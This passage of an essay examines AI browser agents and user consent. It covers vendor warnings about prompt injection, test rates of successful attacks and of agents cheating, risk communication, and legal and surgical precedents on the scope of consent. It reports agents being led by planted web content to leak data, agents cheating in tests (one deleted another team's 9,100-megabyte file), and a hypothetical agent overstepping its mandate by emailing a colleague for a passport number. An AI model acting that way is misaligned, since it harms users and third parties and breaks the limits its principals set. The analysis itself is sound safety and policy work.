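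Perplexity's help page for administrators, *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* by Morales, says that the company's defences keep its Comet browser "both safe and intuitive to use", and mentions no remaining risk. By contrast, Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which covers agents in Windows, warned that planted content could lead an agent to leak data or install malware.

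| Product | Where the user sees the warning | Figure for the risk | What the vendor asks her to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Help page, and a caution about the "always allow" option | Under 0.08% of attacks in Anthropic's own tests | Stick to trusted sites, use a separate browser profile, and stop the task if Claude behaves oddly |
| Google auto browse | Help page, and a pop-up in Chrome | None | Monitor tasks and read confirmation requests closely |
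| ChatGPT's browsers and Codex | Help pages, and "Elevated Risk" labels on some settings | None | Check sites and confirmation requests, and stop the task if something is wrong |
| Perplexity Comet | No warning on the administrators' page | None | Approve sensitive steps when Comet asks |
| Windows agents | Support page about the setting | None | Turn the feature on only if she understands the security implications |

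Most of this text is on help pages, which users see only if they go looking. The exceptions are more useful because they address a specific choice the user is making. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* advises people to select "Always allow actions on this site" only for sites they completely trust. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* puts the "Elevated Risk" label on a setting that stops the Codex coding agent from asking before it uses a website.

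Microsoft's feature was off until an administrator turned it on, so the warning at least came before the risk. But the setting applied to everyone who used the computer, including people who had seen no warning.

Anthropic's advice about Claude in Chrome seems to conflict with its advertising. The company strongly advises against using the product to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or deal with sites that contain other people's personal information. The last category includes the traveller's inbox, which contains her cousin's address. Yet Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends the product for internal dashboards and vendor portals, using the customer's existing logins. A customer who used it this way could find after an attack that she had ignored the warning. Following all of the advice would keep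 her fairly safe, but mainly because she would seldom use the product.

### The Trajectory Labs tests

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, measured how often prompt injection worked on Claude Code and Codex. It wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or sensitive data theft.

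| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, automatic mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks switched off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, those percentages amount to 42 successful attacks in 720 with automated review and 137 with full access. With full access, an attack only has to get past the model, but with automated review, the harmful action must also pass a second check. That check seems to have stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The type of task mattered too, since OpenAI's models did worse when they operated a browser through screenshots. A warning therefore cannot state the risk of using Codex as a single figure.

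The Claude models resisted nearly everything in this test even without the extra checks, so the setting for those checks made little difference. Additional safeguards mattered more in Anthropic's own later browser tests, which used harder attacks from professional testers. Of the attacks that reached Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded without the safeguards and none did with them. With the safeguards on, 0.3% still succeeded against Fable 5, all in what Anthropic calls low-severity scenarios.

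The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between settings. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the web through its own browser tool, which lacked the safeguards in each vendor's browser extension. It had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI updated its automated review shortly before Anthropic published the results. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in material the agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

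These percentages measure how often an attack works once somebody has attempted it, not how likely an agent is to harm its user on an ordinary day. Nobody knows how often a typical user faces such an attempt. Suppose that one page in 100,000 contains a competent attack and that the traveller's agent reads 200 pages to book a trip. It would meet an attack on about one trip in 500. At a success rate of 5.83%, she would suffer harm on roughly one trip in 8,600, and at 19.03%, on one in 2,600. If attacks were ten times as common, harm would be ten times as common too.

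A user targeted by a determined attacker faces a higher risk, because the attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

Even a test in which every attack fails has limits. A model that fell for 0.4% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of resisting all 720 attempts if they were independent, and ten runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. New attacks are a bigger worry. In August, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's automatic mode that he says works 80% of the time. Even after another assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison advised against using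 such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

A figure in a warning needs a date and a description of the test. Anthropic's 0.08% comes from an internal test of Opus 4.8 against known techniques, so users of another model can't rely on it to predict how that model will handle a technique nobody has tried yet.

### What research on browser warnings found

Web browsers have warned people about dangerous sites for decades, and researchers have studied how people respond. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent sixty participants simulated phishing messages, which lure people to fake websites. When a warning interrupted participants and made them choose, 79% heeded it. Only one participant heeded a warning that appeared without blocking the page, and a warning on a help page is even more passive than that.

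In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings appear when a site can't properly prove its identity, and people clicked through 33% of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These rates are probably higher partly because certificate warnings are so often false alarms from honest but badly configured sites. The results count against the idea that people ignore every warning. They also suggest that a vendor wastes its users' attention by warning them about every unfamiliar page.

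A better-designed warning can lead people to act more safely without helping them understand the risk. Felt and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, rewrote Chrome's certificate warning in plain language and made the safe choice the obvious button. Nearly 30% more of all users turned back, but the researchers conceded that people did not understand the warning well. The redesign improved safety but did little for informed consent, because many of the people it protected still didn't know what the danger was.

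Warnings seem to get more attention when they include personal details. In *Using Personal Examples to Improve Risk Communication* (2014), Harbach and colleagues changed Android's permission screen to show people examples of their own data, such as photographs an app could access. Participants paid more attention to the permissions and tended to favour apps that asked for fewer. When the traveller connects her inbox, an agent vendor could similarly display three of her real subject lines beside the sentence "A malicious web page could trick the agent into sending these to someone else".

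Even a good warning would become less effective if it appeared before every task, because users would get used to it. The most useful warnings appear rarely and name a specific action, such as "The agent is about to send your passport number to a site you have not visited". But software can issue such a warning only when it has detected something odd, and by then it could often block the action instead. The attacks that get through tend to be the ones that no software detected, and a vendor can warn users about those only in general terms beforehand.

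Agents can also stop existing browser warnings from reaching people. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports on an academic study of eight browser agents released or updated in 2025. Six showed no warning when researchers sent them to a known phishing test page, and one clicked through a certificate warning on its own. The products may have improved since, but a user who relies on browser warnings could be less protected with an agent than without one.

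### Watching the agent

Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" with its auto browse feature, and says its safeguards "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". In *Help right where you need it*, Google advertises the same feature by inviting people to "Sit back and put Gemini on auto browse". Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and the agent can run several at once.

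The advice suits OpenAI's cloud browser even less. OpenAI tells users to check screenshots and stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but it also advertises that ChatGPT can keep working after they close their computer. ChatGPT pauses for confirmation before payments and other consequential actions, so a user who has gone to bed can still refuse a payment in the morning. But she can't see the agent open the wrong site while she is asleep.

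Even a user who watches the agent may see no sign of an attack. The planted text may be invisible to her, and data can leave in the background while the agent's visible answers look normal, according to a summary of OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. If she does see something wrong, it may be too late, because pressing "Stop" doesn't bring back an email the agent has already sent. Her attention may also lapse. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

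Watching also defeats the purpose of delegating. If the agent takes ten minutes to fill a shopping cart and the user has to watch the whole time, she might as well have filled it herself. Futurism's *Agent Grift* makes roughly this complaint. A vendor could answer that Google asks for extra vigilance only with important tasks and sensitive accounts, which is sensible. Watching does catch visible mistakes, such as a wrong date or a second hotel room, but it is a poor defence against prompt injection because the attacker wants the user to notice nothing.

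Other advice in the same warnings is much better. A separate browser profile with no access to the user's bank account takes a few minutes to set up and works even when no one is paying attention. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends giving an agent only the data its task requires and avoiding broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". For people at higher risk, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that switches off live web access and other features an attacker could use to extract data. The setting also switches off the agent, so users can't have this protection while using it.

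### Information and blame

The vendors' best argument is that they are doing what critics of fine print have demanded. They know of a serious danger they can't remove, and the duty to disclose material risks requires them to say so. OpenAI argues that some people are comfortable with risks the industry hasn't fully addressed and should be able to decide for themselves. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) credited Anthropic with devoting most of its launch post to security risks, even though he strongly expected that nobody could build such an extension safely. If vendors lost lawsuits because of their frankness, they would have a reason to copy Perplexity's reassuring tone.

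This is a good defence of the sentences that describe the danger, but it doesn't cover the accompanying sentences about responsibility. Anthropic's safety page ends by saying that users "remain responsible" for purchases, messages and data the agent accesses. Google's warning has a similar line, which the blog post *Why You Shouldn’t Use Google’s Chrome “Auto Browse” Agentic AI* (2026) attacks as leaving customers to pay for the company's errors. Users need to know who will pay, but telling them doesn't make the arrangement fair. A vendor could describe the danger just as candidly while promising to cover the losses.

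The warnings both inform users and shift blame onto them. The description of the danger, the caution beside "always allow" and the advice to use a separate profile inform the people who see them. The advice to monitor the agent mostly shifts blame. Few users can do it, and those who did still wouldn't catch many attacks, but after an attack the vendor could say that the traveller should have been watching.

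Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which covers American product law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safer design where one is available. Automated review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, so a vendor that left it out and told customers to be careful would have a weak excuse. A warning is more appropriate for the remaining 42 attacks, which no setting available in that test would have stopped.

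The traveller could knowingly accept that remaining risk if the warning appeared when she connected her inbox and included an option to share only the wedding invitation. If she never opened the help page, it is evidence in court of what Anthropic knew about the danger, but not of what she accepted.

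## Whether users can make sense of an agent's error rates

A number makes a warning easier to weigh, but only if the user can interpret it. Suppose a vendor told the traveller that its agent was "99% reliable". She would need to know what the figure measured, such as single clicks, whole bookings or customers who never complained. She would also have to work out what it meant for a year of errands, and most people find that kind of arithmetic hard.

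### What a reliability figure measures

The most commonly reported figure is the share of test tasks that an agent completes on one try. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only this figure, often from a single run. An agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this on a standard set of computer tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten tries but only about 36% on all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 70.2% success rate on a single run and solved 61.2% of the tasks on all three of its runs. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 78%, but someone who relies on an agent to pay the rent every month needs to know how consistently it succeeds.

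Two agents can also have the same success rate but differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose each completes 90% of hotel bookings. The first always succeeds at nine hotels in ten and always fails at the tenth, perhaps because it misreads that hotel's calendar. The second has a 90% chance of succeeding at any hotel. Customers of the first agent can learn which hotels to avoid, but customers of the second have no way to know which bookings to check.

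*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. Each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first hotel agent therefore scores 1 and the second 0.64.

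Real agents fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. Few people would trust an agent with a credit card at either success rate, but METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a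 few faulty ones could distort the result. Users might also take "12 hours" to mean that the agent can safely work alone all day, which METR expressly denies.

Success rates leave out much of the harm an agent can do, since it might book the right flight but also send the traveller's passport number to a stranger. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure safety by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent broke a rule by the average severity of the violations. They keep this measure out of their overall score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. In their simulated airline customer-service tasks, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but overall reliability improved only slightly across the 15 models tested, which were released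 between early 2024 and mid-2026. An improvement in an agent's abilities therefore doesn't mean that its reliability has improved as much.

### How small errors add up

Suppose booking a trip takes an agent 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The chance that all 100 go right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would have to get about 9,999 steps in 10,000 right. But many errors do no damage, because an agent that clicks on July instead of June can notice and go back. The share of correct bookings could therefore be much higher than 37%.

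Errors that survive to the end of the task matter more. Suppose that one task in 1,000 ends in a serious error, and that the traveller comes to rely on her agent for 20 tasks a week, or 1,040 a year. Her chance of a year without a serious error is 0.999 to the power of 1,040, or about 35%, so her chance of at least one is about 65%. She probably would not have guessed this from "99.9% reliable".

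That calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. If they always came in batches of five, the average user would still have about one a year, but only 19% of users would have any, and each of those would have at least five. Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of task. Suppose 1% of tasks have a one-in-ten chance of going seriously wrong and the rest have none. The average error rate is still one in 1,000, but a user who never gives her agent a risky task will have no serious errors, while one who gives it a risky task every week is almost certain to have one within the year. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that errors do cluster by kind of task.

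The way a vendor presents a repeated risk can change what people decide. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people the tiny risk of injury on a single car journey and others the much larger risk over a lifetime of driving. In the lifetime group, 39% said the figure would make them wear a seat belt more, compared with 10% in the single-journey group. The study recorded what people said they would do, and some may not have done it. An agent's risk per task resembles the risk per journey, so a vendor that gave only that number would make the danger easy to dismiss.

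### The Gray Swan figures

Some agents misbehave far more often than others in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

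As with prompt injection, the traveller can't work out her own risk from a test rate unless she knows how often her errands would give an agent the opportunity to cheat. The table uses two invented frequencies, one task in 200 and one in 20,000, to show how much her risk depends on this. For each, it gives the chance that the agent cheats at least once in a year of 1,040 tasks.

| Model | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's test | Yearly chance at 1 in 200 | Yearly chance at 1 in 20,000 |
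|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 34% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 93% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 96% | 3.2% |

A user's choice of model matters a great deal if opportunities to cheat are common, but if they are rare, even the worst model would probably go all year without cheating her. Not every instance would harm her either, since some cheating only wastes time, and a spending cap or a permission prompt might stop the rest.

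The rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% is just above that range and must have its own margin of error, so chance could explain part of the gap between the two models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain.

How testers word a task can matter as much as which model they test. In Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), a version of Astra released before 6.2 was told that its chess games were a test of "your ability", and it used a chess program in all 20. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help, it used the program in none of five games. Wording também affects ordinary success rates. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raised the GPT-5 agent's success rate on a single try from 57.6% to 68.1% by making the instructions clearer. A traveller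 who makes vague requests therefore faces a higher error rate than one who specifies her dates.

Counting real incidents doesn't solve the problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and classes 3.4% of them as severe. The reports are unverified and, like the incidents Wang and colleagues sorted, can't show how often agents misbehave.

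### Risk literacy and the format of the number

Even an accurate error rate is useless to someone who can't interpret it. In *Statistical Numeracy for Health* (2010), Galesic and Garcia-Retamero tested national samples of Americans and Germans. About a quarter in each country could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk. Only about a quarter of the Americans and just under half of the Germans could convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1%. If a vendor told its customers that 0.1% of tasks end in a serious error, many of them would probably be unsure whether that was good or bad.

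The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer blames much of this confusion on the way experts present numbers. They often don't say what a percentage refers to. In 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Forecasters mean that it rains on three in ten of the days for which they make that forecast, but many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. People can easily misread "99% reliable" in the same way.

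Gigerenzer's best-known remedy is the natural frequency, which replaces percentages with counts of cases. Suppose 1% of an agent's bookings are wrong, and an automatic check flags 90% of the wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones. A user who sees a flag may well think the booking is almost certainly wrong. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 bookings are wrong, and the check flags 9 of them along with about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of those 59 flagged bookings, or about 15%, are wrong. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems of this kind, 16% of the answers were right with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies, so more than half were still wrong in the better format.

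Relative risks can mislead people even when the arithmetic is correct. In 1995, British authorities warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Relative figures can also make a product sound safer than it is. A vendor that cut serious errors from 2 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000 could advertise "half the errors". But for someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a week, the chance of at least one serious error in a year would fall only from about 88% to 65%.

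Another aid is the icon array, a grid of symbols with one for each person or case and the affected ones coloured in. *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) found that these grids helped people understand how much a treatment reduced a risk, whether or not they were good with numbers. For an agent, a grid of 1,000 tasks with one coloured square would look reassuring, but the same error rate over a year would colour in 65 squares on a grid of 100 regular users.

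### What people do with an AI's accuracy

People who understand an AI's accuracy rate may still use it badly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions, saw an AI's answer and then saw its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answer, they were right only 49.8% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by copying the AI's answers. Participants who were surer of their own answer were less likely to switch. Explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

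People adjust somewhat to how certain an AI seems. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. But they were almost as confident when the AI's advice was wrong (5.7) as when it was right (5.8).

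In both experiments, people were free to ignore the advice. An agent may act before its user has formed an opinion, so trusting it too much could harm her more than trusting it too little.

An agent's stated confidence would help a user if it showed her which bookings to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have become better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But the models have not consistently improved at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest did worse at this on one of the two sets of tasks. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence in every booking and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from its confidence which bookings to check.

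The best evidence suggests that vendors lose little trust by admitting uncertainty if they use numbers. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague words such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced it more. Some loss of trust may also help users. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that when an AI prefaced its answers to medical questions with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more answers right.

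### A disclosure for the Lisbon trip

A vendor that followed this research might show the traveller something like the following when she connects her card. The numbers are invented.

> In our November tests, the agent booked 960 of every 1,000 trips as asked. It made 39 mistakes that could be undone for free and 1 serious mistake, meaning one that cost money or exposed private messages. Our previous agent made 3 serious mistakes per 1,000 trips. On websites it has not used before, the current agent could make as many as 10. About 65 of every 100 people who give it 20 tasks a week will have a serious mistake within a year. A $1,200 spending limit caps what you can lose on bookings, but it does not protect your messages.

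The text states what each number counts, gives all the test results per 1,000 trips, and compares the new agent with the old one in absolute terms. It gives the uncertainty as a range, calculates the yearly figure for her, and separates harmless mistakes from serious ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that agents that handle money get separate results for success, rule-breaking and recovery instead of one combined score, with minimum acceptable results set before testing. That would stop a vendor from choosing whichever measure turned out best.

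The sentence about 65 people in 100 is the weakest because it assumes that all their tasks are as risky as booking a trip and that errors are independent. If the rate on unfamiliar websites were 10 in 1,000, nearly all 100 people would have a serious mistake. A more careful version would read "at least 65 on our test results, and possibly almost everyone", which would mislead fewer people. The disclosure also doesn't show whether errors cluster, so a vendor that knew its agent usually failed on one airline's site should name the airline.

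Nobody seems to have tested a disclosure like this on agent users, and the experiment with the 76% figure is a reason for caution. The sentence about the spending limit may help her more than all the statistics, because it gives her something to do. But the numbers would help her meet Faden and Beauchamp's standard of substantial understanding, which requires her to grasp roughly how likely a serious mistake is and what she could lose, but not to calculate anything.

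### The objection that no honest figure exists

A vendor could object that any such disclosure would be false precision, because nobody has tested the agent on her particular trip and websites change every day. Leading testers report similar difficulties. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it got 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these measurements robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one widely used test because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

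Good test scores may not carry over to real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities.

This is a good objection to a single percentage, but it doesn't justify giving users no numbers at all. A vendor can honestly report an upper limit on the error rate. If an agent completes 3,000 varied test bookings without a serious error, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that its true rate on bookings like those is below about 1 in 1,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, a regular user has a 65% chance of a serious error within a year.

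Comparisons can also hold when the absolute numbers are unknown. In the table of Gray Swan's results, making opportunities to cheat a hundred times rarer cut each model's yearly risk by a factor of about 30 to 100 without changing the models' order. Such a ranking applies only to the hazard measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, were among the most resistant to prompt injection. A user who worries mainly about attacks through her inbox might therefore choose a different model from one who worries about an agent taking shortcuts with shared files.

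For some tasks, an honest estimate of the error rate will span a very wide range. If it ran from one serious error in 10,000 tasks to one in ten, the traveller could not use it to predict what would happen to her. But she could still conclude, before connecting her inbox, that she shouldn't give the agent anything she couldn't bear to lose.

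## Whether approving a task covers what the agent improvises later

Even an agent that makes no errors can do things its user never agreed to. The traveller approved a goal, a trip to Lisbon for under $1,200, and left the agent to decide how to arrange it. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a table at the best sushi restaurant. To do this, the agent has to visit many websites the user never named, look up her location and calendar, and submit a reservation for her.

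Suppose the traveller's agent improvises three times. The $420 flight she picked sells out at checkout, so the agent switches to another airline's $510 flight. On that airline's site, the agent clicks "Accept all" on a banner requesting permission to track visitors. The airline also requires a passport number to sell the ticket. The agent finds none in her inbox but sees that a colleague arranged her last business trip, so it emails him from her account to ask for the number. Each step helps complete the booking, but she had considered none of them.

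### Intention, communication and evidence

Philosophers use "scope" for the range of acts that a person's consent permits. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) compares three accounts of what determines it. On one account, consent covers whatever the person intends to permit. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the related view that consent is an attitude, which a person can have without communicating it. An intention account gives the traveller the most control. But the agent has no access to her unspoken intentions, and she had no intentions about a tracking banner she didn't know existed.

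A stricter account also requires successful communication, so the other party must correctly understand that she intends to permit the act. Dougherty rejects both accounts because people can permit things they never intended to. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a woman who lends a friend her summer house and tells him to bring his dog, which she believes is a golden retriever. The dog is actually a Labrador, which she never intended to allow, but surely he may still bring it.

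On Dougherty's own account, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting her as intending her consent to cover it. The evidence includes conventions, past dealings and anything the other party would learn from the enquiries he ought to make. He needs more evidence when a misunderstanding would do more harm. This account suits AI agents fairly well, since an agent with access to a user's inbox has plenty of evidence about her and can ask her a question in seconds.

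Woodard objects that the account is very demanding, because applying it means weighing context, history, personality and the burden of finding out more. An agent would have to do this at every step. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects instead that Dougherty confuses what someone consented to with whether the other party should have checked. Ichikawa imagines saying yes to a neighbourly request to use his back yard, but a passing train drowns out his answer. He thinks he has consented, but that the person who asked should still check before inviting friends over.

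The dispute matters if the traveller really was happy with any flight within her budget but worded her request ambiguously. On Dougherty's account, her consent doesn't cover the second flight until the agent has better evidence. On Ichikawa's account, her consent does cover it, but the agent should have checked. Ichikawa's version seems more useful for complaints, because it lets a customer object to a careless agent even when she likes the result.

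### Authority in agency law

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for centuries, as people have sent others to buy and sell for them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, says that an agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what his principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to do it. This includes incidental authority to take steps that the principal's objectives require or that ordinarily go with them. A human travel agent told to book a flight could therefore pay a compulsory airport fee without checking with the client first.

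Apparent authority protects outsiders by binding a principal when something she said or did leads them to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. If a shop owner introduces someone to suppliers as her manager, she has to pay for the ordinary stock he orders, even if she privately told him not to order any. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) describes European law as broadly similar, with a user bound only within the authority she granted unless apparent authority applies.

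These rules help with AI agents because they depend on what a sensible helper would have understood the user to want. But the Restatement's commentary says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) takes the same approach. It allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

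This makes it harder for the traveller to dispute a purchase. Someone whose human agent went too far can argue that the agent lacked authority, but it would be odd to say that a tool exceeded its authority. However, the Act's drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously, and their comments leave courts free to adapt. The federal E-Sign Act (2000) accepts contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, but does not define when that condition is met. Under these statutes, the traveller can therefore be bound by a purchase she never saw, but she is not necessarily bound by every purchase her agent makes.

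The comparison with a human agent also fails when the agent exceeds its authority. A human agent who does this breaches a duty to his principal, and if the principal isn't bound by the act, the agent generally has to compensate the outsider who relied on him. Software can't compensate anyone, and the vendor's terms usually disclaim liability, so the loss tends to fall on the traveller or the airline, though neither chose the act.

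A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the traveller keeps the ticket after learning that the agent booked the more expensive flight, she has probably ratified the purchase. She must know the material facts, though, so she can't ratify tracking that she never hears about.

Even an authorised purchase may come with terms the user didn't expect. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that two fares within the same travel policy can carry different refund rights and arbitration clauses. He thinks users have a stronger argument against unfair terms when an agent handles the checkout, because they have no realistic chance to read the terms. But he expects courts to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms.

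### Surgeons who did more than the patient agreed to

Anna Mohr consulted an ear specialist in St Paul, Minnesota, about her right ear and agreed to an operation on it. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found the right ear was better than he had expected and the left was worse, so he operated on the left. He did it skilfully, but Mohr said it had greatly impaired her hearing. A jury awarded her $14,322.50, which the trial judge considered excessive.

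The state's supreme court agreed that there should be a new trial but let her claim proceed. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown wrote that a patient authorises her surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". An operation without consent was wrongful even if the surgeon meant well and made no mistake, although a jury would consider his good faith and the benefit to her when setting damages. Brown made an exception for a surgeon who discovers an unexpected danger to the patient's life or health during an agreed operation, who may deal with it without further consent.

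The surgeon also argued that Mohr's family doctor had been in the room and had not objected. The court replied that she had asked him there to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed he could consent for her. Similarly, an automated reviewer that lets an agent's action through may make the action safer, but its approval does not count as the user's consent.

Later courts gave surgeons more freedom. In Bennan v. Parsonnet (1912), a New Jersey surgeon operated on a patient who had agreed to a hernia repair on one side of his body, and repaired a dangerous hernia on the other side instead. Judge Garrison argued that the rule in Mohr dated from a time when patients were awake during surgery and could answer questions. Since an anaesthetised patient can't answer, he argued, the law should treat the surgeon the patient chose as his representative, within the "general lines" of the agreed treatment.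 The surgeon still could not perform a different kind of operation or one whose risks the patient had not contemplated.

North Carolina's supreme court extended this reasoning in Kennedy v. Parrott (1956), where a surgeon had punctured ovarian cysts while removing an appendix. According to LexPlug's *Kennedy v. Parrott*, courts there would treat consent to major internal surgery as general, covering treatment of any diseased condition the surgeon found in the area of the original incision if sound professional judgment called for it.

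Kentucky's highest court was stricter in *Tabor v. Scobee* (1952), where a surgeon had removed a young woman's fallopian tubes during an operation on her appendix. Waiting to remove them might have been harmful or even fatal, but the court found that there was still time to ask for consent. It would have been more lenient if he had removed an inflamed appendix while operating on the tubes, presumably because the tubes matter much more to a patient's life.

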